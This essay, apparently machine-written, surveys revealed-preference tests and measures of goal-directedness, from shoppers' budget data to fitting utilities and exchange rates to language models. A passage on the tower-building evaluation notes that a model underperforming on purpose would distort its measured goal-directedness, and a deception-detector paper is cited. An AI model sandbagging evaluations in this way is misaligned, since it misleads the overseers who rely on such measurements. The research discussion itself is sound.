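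In the example, the price ratios between the two days are 1/2 and 2, whichever day we start from, and their average is 1.25. A shopper who divides Tuesday's money evenly among the goods therefore buys a bundle that would have cost 25 percent more than Monday's budget. Monday's purchase reveals a preference over Tuesday's bundle only if Tuesday's spending leans heavily toward the goods that were cheaper on Monday. As the number of goods grows, the share of possible divisions that lean far enough shrinks exponentially. Longer circles are no easier to complete, since more steps must hold at once, and adding goods doesn't add circles because the number of purchases is fixed.

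The theorem doesn't imply that each additional good weakens the test. If our shop also sells bread at $1 on both days, the area stays at exactly 8/9, because the result still depends on how the shopper divides the rest of the money between apples and milk. The formula also gives a very loose bound on the rate. For the example with 20 goods, the constant in the proof guarantees only that at most 87 percent of pairs violate GARP, when the true figure is 0.4 percent. Measuring how fast the test loses content in practice therefore requires simulation.

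### Simulations with grocery prices

Crawford and Tian matched the spread of prices in their simulations to scanner data on nearly a million grocery transactions by 2,100 households in and around Denver between 1993 and 1995. With 10 purchases, the area exceeds 0.9 at 9 goods and 0.95 at 11 goods, and most supermarkets sell many more goods than that.

More purchases help only a little. Doubling them to 20 moves the two thresholds to 13 and 15 goods, and even with 50 purchases, the area reaches 0.95 by 20 goods. Making relative prices more alike helps more, because the budgets then cross more often. With 25 purchases, halving the spread of the logarithmic prices moves the 0.9 threshold from 14 goods to 42.

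Experimenters have an advantage over researchers who study real shops because they can choose the prices. Crawford and Tian extended a well-known 25-budget design to 20 goods and got an area of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for grocery prices. Some experimenters choose each new budget so that the subject can just afford the previous bundle, which should make inconsistency easy to detect. With 10 goods and 20 purchases, however, this design has an area of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for budgets drawn independently. A single extreme price can push the next budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others.

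Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that inconsistent shoppers choose at random. They compare ten consistent grocery trips to passing a ten-question multiple-choice exam, which a student might do by guessing. They assume that purchases never respond too sharply to small price changes, and calculate a number of purchases that is enough to detect a shopper who departs from utility maximization by a given amount. This number grows exponentially with the number of goods. If the limit on how sharply purchases respond is ten times the departure one wants to detect, each additional good multiplies the main term by ten. A better method might need fewer purchases.

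Real people do still fail tests with many goods. Andreoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Reinhard Sippel with eight goods and ten budgets, in which 57 percent of subjects violated GARP, though very few did so severely. They also cite studies of supermarket data that found frequent violations, most of them small. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts possible choices as if all were equally likely. A household that buys the same few things every week is nothing like a shopper who spreads money thinly over the whole store. A failure counts against the hypothesis however many goods there are, but a pass counts for less and less as their number grows. (When Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests testing language models in richer settings than the two-good budgets used so far, the tests will therefore need many more choices if "richer" means more goods.)

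### Dividing the goods into groups

With 24 goods and 10 purchases, the area is 0.9996, so the hypothesis that the shopper maximizes some increasing function of 24 known features rules out only 4 in 10,000 possible sets of choices. That is barely more than if the features had not been fixed. The exact figure is specific to shopping, but other long lists of features probably weaken the test in a similar way, because situations rarely match on every feature and there are fewer chances for choices to be inconsistent. To rule out much behavior, the test therefore needs a feature space that is small or structured, as well as fixed in advance.

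The standard way to add structure is to assume that preferences are *separable*. The goods fall into groups, and how a shopper ranks bundles within one group doesn't depend on what the shopper has from the others. With a group of foods $f$ and a group of clothes $c$, *weak separability* means that

$$u(f,c)=V\big(v_1(f),\,v_2(c)\big)$$

where $V$ can be any increasing function. *Additive separability* requires $V$ to be a sum, so that $u=v_1(f)+v_2(c)$. Under either assumption, one can test the food purchases without knowing anything about the clothes.

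Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, observes that every empirical study of consumption assumes some form of separability, openly or not. Researchers analyze grocery purchases without the rest of a household's spending, or one year's spending without the next. Varian's theorem shows why they need such an assumption. Without it, a single unrecorded variable would be enough to make any observed choices consistent with utility maximization.

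Separability restores empirical content because the purchases must pass a consistency test within every group, and each group has fewer goods than the full list. The trade-offs between groups must also be consistent. Crawford and Tian estimated the effect for 24 goods and 10 purchases.

| Assumption about the 24 goods | Share of possible choices that pass |
|---|---|
| No groups | 0.9996 |
| Three groups of eight, weakly separable | At most 0.73 |
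| Three groups of eight, additively separable | 0.66 |
| Six groups of four, weakly separable | At most 0.07 |
| Six groups of four, additively separable | 0.005 |

The figures for weak separability are upper limits because Crawford and Tian checked only that the purchases satisfy GARP overall and within each group. Purchases can pass both checks and still not come from weakly separable preferences. Echenique proved that checking the full condition is NP-complete even with nine goods, so there is probably no method that is fast on all large data sets.

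Echenique's proof turns a logic puzzle into a list of purchases. Each true-or-false variable in the puzzle becomes a pair of bundles, and preferring one bundle to the other stands for "true". The pair appears once for each place where the variable occurs, each time alongside different amounts of other goods. Separability requires the shopper to rank the pair the same way every time, so finding separable preferences that fit the purchases means solving the puzzle. Additive separability is much easier to check, because its conditions are linear. For weak separability, Gauthier and colleagues propose an approximate test that avoids the difficulty but sometimes rejects shoppers who satisfy the condition.

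With groups of eight, about two thirds of possible choices still pass, so assuming separability makes the test much stricter only if the groups are small. Small groups are also more likely to be wrong. Somebody who buys more crackers whenever there is cheese in the house may fail a test that puts the two in different groups, despite maximizing an ordinary utility function. Crawford and De Rock suggest comparing the two tests. If purchases satisfy GARP but fail the stricter condition, the problem is the separability assumption, not utility maximization. But with 24 goods and 10 purchases, nearly any set of choices satisfies GARP, so passing it would be very weak evidence that the shopper maximizes anything.

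The researcher also has to fix the groups before anyone looks at the purchases. There are about 4.5 trillion ways to sort 24 goods into six groups of four. If random choices pass the additive test under 0.5 percent of these groupings, they pass under more than 20 billion of them on average. A researcher who could pick the grouping afterward would have most of the freedom that fixing the goods was supposed to remove.

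A weighted sum of the goods is stricter still. A shopper who values apples and milk at fixed weights will spend everything on whichever gives more value per dollar, and will be willing to buy both only at the one price ratio where they tie. Anyone who buys both at two different price ratios therefore fails, and the area is zero. The hypothesis is as restrictive as it could be, but most real shoppers would fail it. If all of them did, Selten's measure would be zero minus zero, the same score as for utility over whole histories, which everyone passes.

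## Telling a goal from a fitted utility function

Fixing in advance which features may distinguish outcomes is not enough to show that a utility function describes a goal. Suppose height is the only such feature, and the hypothesis is that a falling stone maximizes a utility function that favors low places. A single stone that floated upward would refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis passes every test, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the stone wants to reach the ground.

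Most proposals for what to add go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Attributing a goal to the stone doesn't help. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and we can predict the whole path from Newton's laws without assuming that the stone wants anything.

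### Short goals and long tables

One way to make Dennett's idea precise is to count a utility function as a goal only if it is much shorter to state than the behavior it explains. The usual measure of length is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the function or the behavior.

Suppose the twitching robot makes thirty jerks instead of three. Its policy then has $2^{30}-1$ entries, over a billion, each "left" or "right". If the entries follow no pattern, no program much shorter than a billion bits can print them. Shah's function needs the same billion bits, plus a few lines to turn the table into scores, so it isn't a goal by this criterion. If the policy is "always jerk left", Shah's function shrinks to "one point for each jerk to the left", but the policy is just as short, so the function again doesn't give a shorter description of the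 behavior. By contrast, the goal of winning at chess takes far less space to state than a table of a chess program's moves in every position.

The chess program's behavior has a shorter description than a table. We can write down the goal, add a procedure that searches for good moves, and let the resulting program print every move. The shortest description of the behavior is therefore never much longer than the goal and the search procedure together. The goal is much shorter than the description of the behavior only if we leave out the search procedure, or if we count running time as well as length.

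Orseau and colleagues ran into this problem. If they ignored running time, describing an agent as a mechanism added at most the length of one general-purpose planner to the description. If they penalized mechanisms for running time but didn't penalize agents for planning time, almost everything risked looking like an agent. They suggested compensating by counting the length of the goal twice, which may work but shows how much the result depends on how length and running time are counted.

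### Goals and mistakes

Real agents also make mistakes, and we can't identify which parts of their behavior are mistakes by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair fits the person if $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy they actually follow.

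A chess player usually wins but sometimes loses her queen to a bishop on the far side of the board. Each of the following pairs produces exactly her moves.

| What she wants | How she turns it into moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Plays well, but overlooks distant bishops when tired |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
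| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward is |
| To lose | Mistakes every reward for its opposite, then plays as in the first row |

The second row is Shah's function again. One might hope that the first row is the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the three rows below it are always close to the minimum. Take the shortest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of those three rows. Each of them is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest pair, whatever that pair is. The last row works because two reversals cancel. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

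$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

so wanting to lose is about as simple an explanation as wanting to win. Watching more games doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that we know the player's whole policy.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behavior is usually longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to include judgments about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even within one person. When psychologists argued with subjects about the Allais choices, some subjects changed their minds about which answer was rational.

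This part is an argument rather than a proof, and all claims about length depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as "0", so the theorem applies only to languages in which basic steps, such as picking the action with the highest reward, take little code.

The result weakens the simplicity criterion less than it may seem to. If the reward function has to be short, the second and third rows fail, because their rewards contain the player's whole policy. But the rewards "nothing" and "to lose" are at least as short as "to win". To exclude them, we have to restrict the planner too, for example by assuming that the player is usually good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one no amount of observation can supply. It is hard to object to when a program beats grandmasters, but it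 is riskier with people, because if we assume they are too competent, we will mistake their biases for desires.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues make an assumption of this kind and then compare the best explanations that use a goal with the best ones that don't. In their terms, a *device* reacts to its inputs by a rule, and an *agent* pursues a goal, taking a best action most of the time and some other action otherwise. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

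$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior})=\frac{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{device})}$$

Each probability on the right is an average over many specific agents or devices. A category that could fit any behavior has to spread its probability over all possible behaviors, so the observed behavior gives it little support.

The test uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These combine into 24 situations, and with four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion deterministic devices. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each category assigns to a path, so a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 7 means that one category makes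 the path about a thousand times more likely than the other does.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if goals may change |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

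The triangle that takes a long detour still counts as an agent, because a device that only reacts to nearby cells would have even more trouble reaching a distant balloon. The triangle that changes direction counts as a device if agents must keep one goal forever, but as an agent if they may switch goals, so its classification depends on what the observer allows an agent to be. The wall-follower's classification also depends on this. Only balloons can be goals, so even a triangle whose goal was to stay near walls would be classified as a device.

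Another weakness of the test is that it shows only which of two explanations is better, even if both are bad. It gives the random path a 92 percent chance of being a device, but a four-sided die would score $100\ln 4\approx138.6$, which is better than either category.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is more clearly an agent. It reacts to the board without searching ahead, but its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. By this standard, a system can be an agent without planning.

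### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two categories with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To turn a utility function into predictions, they use the most random policy that still achieves a given average utility. For a single decision, that policy chooses action $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

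$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,E[U\mid d',s]}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the system goes for higher utility. At $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always takes the best action. In the setting of states and repeated decisions, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;E_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

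with $n_t$ the number of actions available at step $t$. (For longer tasks, $\pi_\beta$ also takes account of later decisions.) Choosing the best $\beta$ means that a clumsy system can still score above zero.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal chances, and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. Let cheese be worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction also gives a move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8, which requires $\beta=\ln2$. The score is

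$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln0.5\approx0.19$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores $\ln2\approx0.69$, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. This is the same kind of reversal as in the chess player's table. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score by checking whether it does worse than chance.

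Often we don't know the utility function. In their method, the observer then names some target variables, scores every utility function of those variables, and keeps the highest score. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three candidates: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and not caring. The result depends largely on the choice of targets, as scoring four mice against three sets of targets shows.

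| Mouse | Whether it gets cheese | Which way it moves | Where the cheese is and which way it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every mouse with a fixed rule gets the maximum in the last column, because a utility function of both situation and action can reward whatever the mouse does. Shah's function works the same way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the targets, and say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore reveal little. If the list of targets is too short, however, the observer can miss a goal. An observer who records only cheese will give 0 to a mouse that always heads for the warmer side of the cage, if warmth is unrelated to the cheese's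 location.

Even with sensible targets, the score may be higher for a narrower goal than the one the system was built for. In one test, an agent in a grid of 40 squares had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the region from one square to three lowered an optimal agent's score for the true reward from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for an unknown utility function stayed between about 32 and 34. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so its behavior fitted a goal of reaching those squares in particular.

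### The mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of this kind don't measure a property of the system. If a mouse wants cheese but there is none in the maze, every path is equally good for it, so searching for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering at random. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

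MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behavior could get in that maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but the score is meant to measure the evidence that behavior provides. If a hungry mouse and a well-fed one wander through an empty maze in the same way, their behavior provides no evidence about which of them wants cheese, and an experimenter would have to add some cheese to find out.

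The example does show how easily a measure can confuse wanting a result with being able to bring it about. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. (Shah is one of the co-authors.) They compare a model's average result with the best result its abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{best result given its abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

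If random choices produce 15 cm towers on average and full use of the model's abilities would produce 17 cm towers, the model scores 0.5 when it builds 16 cm towers.

To find out what a model could do, they gave it parts of the task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Models measured a block more often when estimating its height was the whole task than when it was a step toward building a tower. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025, all now several generations old, did not fully use their abilities on at least one task.

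This is a practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, since it measures a system's errors separately from its goals. But it assumes that the model performs as well as it can on the separate parts. A model that underperformed there too would appear less capable than it is, and therefore more goal-directed than it is.

The problem of *granularity* is harder. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could eat only tomorrow? An experimenter can answer some of these questions, for example by replacing the cheddar with mozzarella. But one can always add another condition to a goal, so no finite set of experiments can separate all the candidates. The example of Maurice's holidays raised the same dispute over how finely to divide outcomes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the similar point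 that several attributions of belief may predict equally well in every situation we care about, and that there may be no fact about which is correct.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method assumes a single agent. If two mice each choose a direction in response to the other, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the usual calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

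They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and that a score describes only how well a system fits a particular model of it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock. We need a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.

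### Relative but not arbitrary

The measure is useful even though it is relative to a chosen target, just as speed is useful even though it is relative to a frame of reference. Once someone names cheese as the target, anyone can calculate that the mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 and the mouse that always goes left scores 0. An observer who names direction instead gets the opposite scores, but the two observers don't disagree, because they are answering different questions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the measure in much this way, arguing that it makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives.

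The comparison with speed is only partly fair, because physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but no rule converts a score for cheese into a score for direction. The score's dependence on the chosen variables also matters more when the purpose is safety. Somebody who worries that an AI system has an unwanted goal may not know which variables to name, and a low score for the wrong variables is no reassurance. Even Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures could be useful, provided people state the assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

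"Arbitrary" is too strong, though, because some descriptions do predict new behavior. Suppose the cheese has always been on the left. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that always goes left have then behaved identically, and both score 0.69 for getting cheese. If we move the cheese to the right, the two hypotheses predict different behavior, and one of them will be wrong. An observer who names the targets before moving the cheese can therefore be proved wrong, which can't happen with Shah's function because it fits any behavior.

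MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the situations a system encounters, and suggest that deliberately changing those situations could separate true goals from spurious ones. This approach is limited if only records of past behavior are available. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on how well anyone can use such records to predict an agent's behavior in a new environment, even assuming the agent acts on an internal model of the world.

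### Looking inside

An observer who can't move the cheese to see whether the mouse follows it may still be able to examine the mouse's brain. Perhaps a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and guides its behavior, which would exclude a robot that twitches on a timer.

Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo gave a formal version in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. The observer has to match each internal state of the system with a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the world. When new input arrives, the next internal state must match the belief that Bayes' rule would give. If the system's actions also solve the decision problem given those beliefs, the observer may interpret the system as an agent. This test rules out far more than fitting a utility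 function to behavior does. But the observer still chooses the decision problem and the matching, so Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the system and the problem together.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found internal plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had built a model of the game into the network. For each square of the board, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's activity whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did much better than similar probes given only the board.

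When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the network sometimes replaced a path that wouldn't work with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could steer the network into forming and carrying out different plans by altering these representations. This is much better evidence than a good fit, because it shows that the plan affects the behavior. But the probes decode the network's plan, and we still have to infer its goal from where the arrows end.

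Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that one can find goals this way in general. Two systems may pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. A further classifier, trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, did no better than chance.

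That result counts against inferring goals from the raw weights of many separately trained networks. It is less relevant to the Sokoban study, which examined the activity of one network while it was playing and then intervened on it. The separately trained networks also only classified data points, so it isn't clear that they had goals.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) scores a policy by how much likelier it is to arise from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. In a variant for language models, Xu and Rivera trained some copies of a model with feedback on a single word fragment per text and others with feedback on every fragment, on the theory that sparser rewards demand more foresight. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart from their internal activity, and it still worked on copies trained on different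 math problems. This shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, but Xu and Rivera assumed, and did not test, that sparse feedback makes a language model more goal-directed.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate fully visible mazes to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the goal of reaching the square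 predicts most of the model's behavior but misses a systematic tendency to go for keys.

They then used probes to decode the model's own map of the maze. The map was blurry, but it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from mistaken beliefs rather than a lack of interest in the goal. Behavior alone couldn't distinguish between those two explanations for the chess player.

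The figure needs some caution because two of the four directions in an open maze often lead closer to the goal, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The true maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. The decoded map predicted them better only when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, and each extra position gives a move another chance to count as right.

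The more serious gap is that nobody has yet shown that the model chooses its moves using the map these probes decode. A probe can pick up information that a network carries but never uses. Altering the activity of a single layer at the points where the probes read the map didn't change the model's moves. Altering every layer at once had an effect only at other points, where the model processes the maze and just before it outputs a move.

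## When stable tradeoff weights are informative

Most research into what AI systems value infers tradeoff weights from the systems' choices rather than examining their internals. If the weights stay the same from one choice to the next, that is evidence of a goal only to the extent that the choices could have revealed something else, such as weights that shifted.

Suppose a program picks delivery routes, each with a speed score and a safety score. Let $w$ be the weight on safety and $1-w$ the weight on speed, so that a route written as (speed, safety) is worth

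$$(1-w)\times\text{speed}+w\times\text{safety}$$

The program picks (5, 2) over (2, 4). These routes are worth $5-3w$ and $2+2w$, so $w$ must be below 0.6. It then picks (1, 5) over (3, 4). These are worth $1+4w$ and $3+w$, so $w$ must be above 2/3, and no fixed weight fits both choices.

A nonlinear function fits both choices. If each of the first four points of safety is worth as much as a point of speed, and the fifth is worth three times as much, the routes in the first choice score 7 and 6, and those in the second score 8 and 7. This function still rises with both speed and safety, but the exchange rate between them is no longer constant.

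Next the program picks (2, 4) over (3, 4). The two routes are equally safe and it takes the slower one, which no function that always rises with speed allows. (A function that sometimes penalizes speed would still fit, because the three choices don't form a circle.)

But suppose the chosen route was always at the top of the screen. If "shown first" counts as a feature and adds one point, a weighted sum with $w=1/2$ fits all three choices.

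| Chosen route, shown first | Rejected route | Score of chosen route | Score of rejected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (2, 4) | 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 3 |
| (1, 5) | (3, 4) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
| (2, 4) | (3, 4) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |

The weights are now perfectly stable, and they imply that the program gives equal weight to speed and safety. But it may just as well be ignoring both and taking whatever is at the top.

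### What would make the weights mean something

Adding a feature after seeing the choices saved the hypothesis from refutation, so researchers have to list the features beforehand. They should leave out an option's position and wording unless they are prepared to say that the program has preferences over them. The list should also be short or have some structure, such as separate groups, because consistency tests rule out less behavior as the number of goods grows.

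The test also needs pairs in which speed and safety conflict. If one route in every pair is both faster and safer, all positive weights predict the same choices, and a pass shows only that the program favors speed and safety. Even the two real tradeoffs above rule out little. A program with a fixed weight picks the safer route whenever its weight is above the pair's threshold. With thresholds of 0.6 and 2/3, three of the four possible patterns of choice fit some weight, so a program that chooses by coin flip passes three times in four. In general, $n$ pairs with different thresholds allow $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible patterns. With ten such pairs, a program that chooses by coin flip passes only 11 times in 1,024.

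The coin-flipper, like Bronars's random shoppers, is a *null model*, a description of how the choices would look if the hypothesis were false. Coin flips are the easiest null model to beat, so a program that follows a crude rule of thumb is often a fairer comparison.

Finally, the weights should be the same across kinds of task. If a program gives up two points of speed for one of safety on a questionnaire but not when it picks routes, those weights describe only how it answers questionnaires.

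### Utilities with random noise

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so one inconsistent answer doesn't refute fixed weights. Researchers usually deal with this by fitting a *random utility model*. Each option has a utility, every choice adds random noise to it, and the option with the higher total wins. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

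$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

so a gap of 1 in utility means that $i$ wins 73 percent of the time.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that every language model literally maximizes a random utility over word fragments, whatever scores it gives them. The model scores every possible next fragment and picks one with a probability that rises with its score. This is mathematically the same as adding independent noise from a particular distribution to each score and picking the fragment with the highest total.

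This representation is as empty as Shah's function unless an option has to keep its utility when it appears in a different question. Buchanan and Foster tested that with two features they had fixed in advance. Twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The utility function had a single weight, $\beta$, for aversion to risk:

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

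In one question, a person chooses between an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent and an expected return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. With returns written as fractions, choosing the first option implies that $\beta$ is above $0.07/0.0419\approx1.67$. The person's answer to another question with a different threshold could contradict that.

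The models rarely or never had circular preferences among investments or preferred an investment with a lower return and more risk than another. All were risk-averse, to degrees that varied by developer. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have particular values of $\beta$, and its choices closely matched those values, so the method can recover a weight the model actually has.

However, moving an investment to another place on the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment worse than both of the others could change how strongly the model preferred one of them to the other. These shifts changed the model's choices only when the investments were nearly tied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models tend to avoid risk in this kind of question, but weaker evidence for any exact value of $\beta$.

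### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known attempt to fit utilities to language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 one-sentence outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and used earlier answers to pick new pairs that looked close in utility.

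They then gave each outcome a normal distribution of utility with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large variance means that the model's opinion of an outcome fluctuates a lot.

Larger models were more coherent. Their choices were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted choices outside the fitted data more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The value of a lottery was also closer to the average value of its prizes in larger models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

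This is a real finding, because the same outcomes recur in many questions and random answers would put a quarter of triples in a circle. But a very coarse ranking would do almost as well. Suppose a model could only sort outcomes into six equally large bands, from terrible to wonderful, and answered at random within a band. Three random outcomes could form a circle only if all three were in the same band, which happens one time in 36, and a quarter of those triples would form one. Circles would therefore turn up in about 0.7 percent of triples. (Mazeika and colleagues asked more often about outcomes that looked close, so their result is somewhat more impressive than this suggests.) The banded model would consistently prefer a kayak to an asteroid, but its answers would not show how many kayaks it would trade for a canoe.

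Mazeika and colleagues interpret their results as the emergence of value systems. The low rate of circular preferences supports the more modest claim that large models rank very different outcomes consistently when asked this kind of question. Claims about tradeoffs need more precision than a consistent ranking provides, and they were the most controversial part of the paper.

### Exchange rates between lives

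To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same thing, such as 10 or 1,000 people from a given country saved from a terminal illness. They fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

They then calculated how many units of one good a model would trade for a given number of another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

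The logarithm makes these ratios very sensitive to differences in utility. If two curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between the goods is $e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$. A utility gap of only $2.3a$ therefore produces a tenfold ratio, and this is the same as the gap between saving 10 people and saving 100 from the same country. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives.

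One critic reran the experiment with the released code and argued that the models may not have understood the question as a choice between lives. The prompt describes two observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer, and a model could read this as asking which piece of news is better. News that somebody in Nigeria has survived malaria is good, but the same news about somebody in the United States is more worrying because it suggests that malaria is spreading there. A model could therefore prefer the first piece of news without valuing a Nigerian life more.

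The critic then reworded the options so that each also mentioned the people who would die, and the exchange rates shrank. For example, "600 Christians are saved" became, in effect, "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die".

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | With the deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

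In this test, the new wording changed the weights but not the ranking. The gaps shrank by about 70 and 80 percent on the logarithmic scale, but Nigerian lives still ranked above Japanese ones and Japanese above American.

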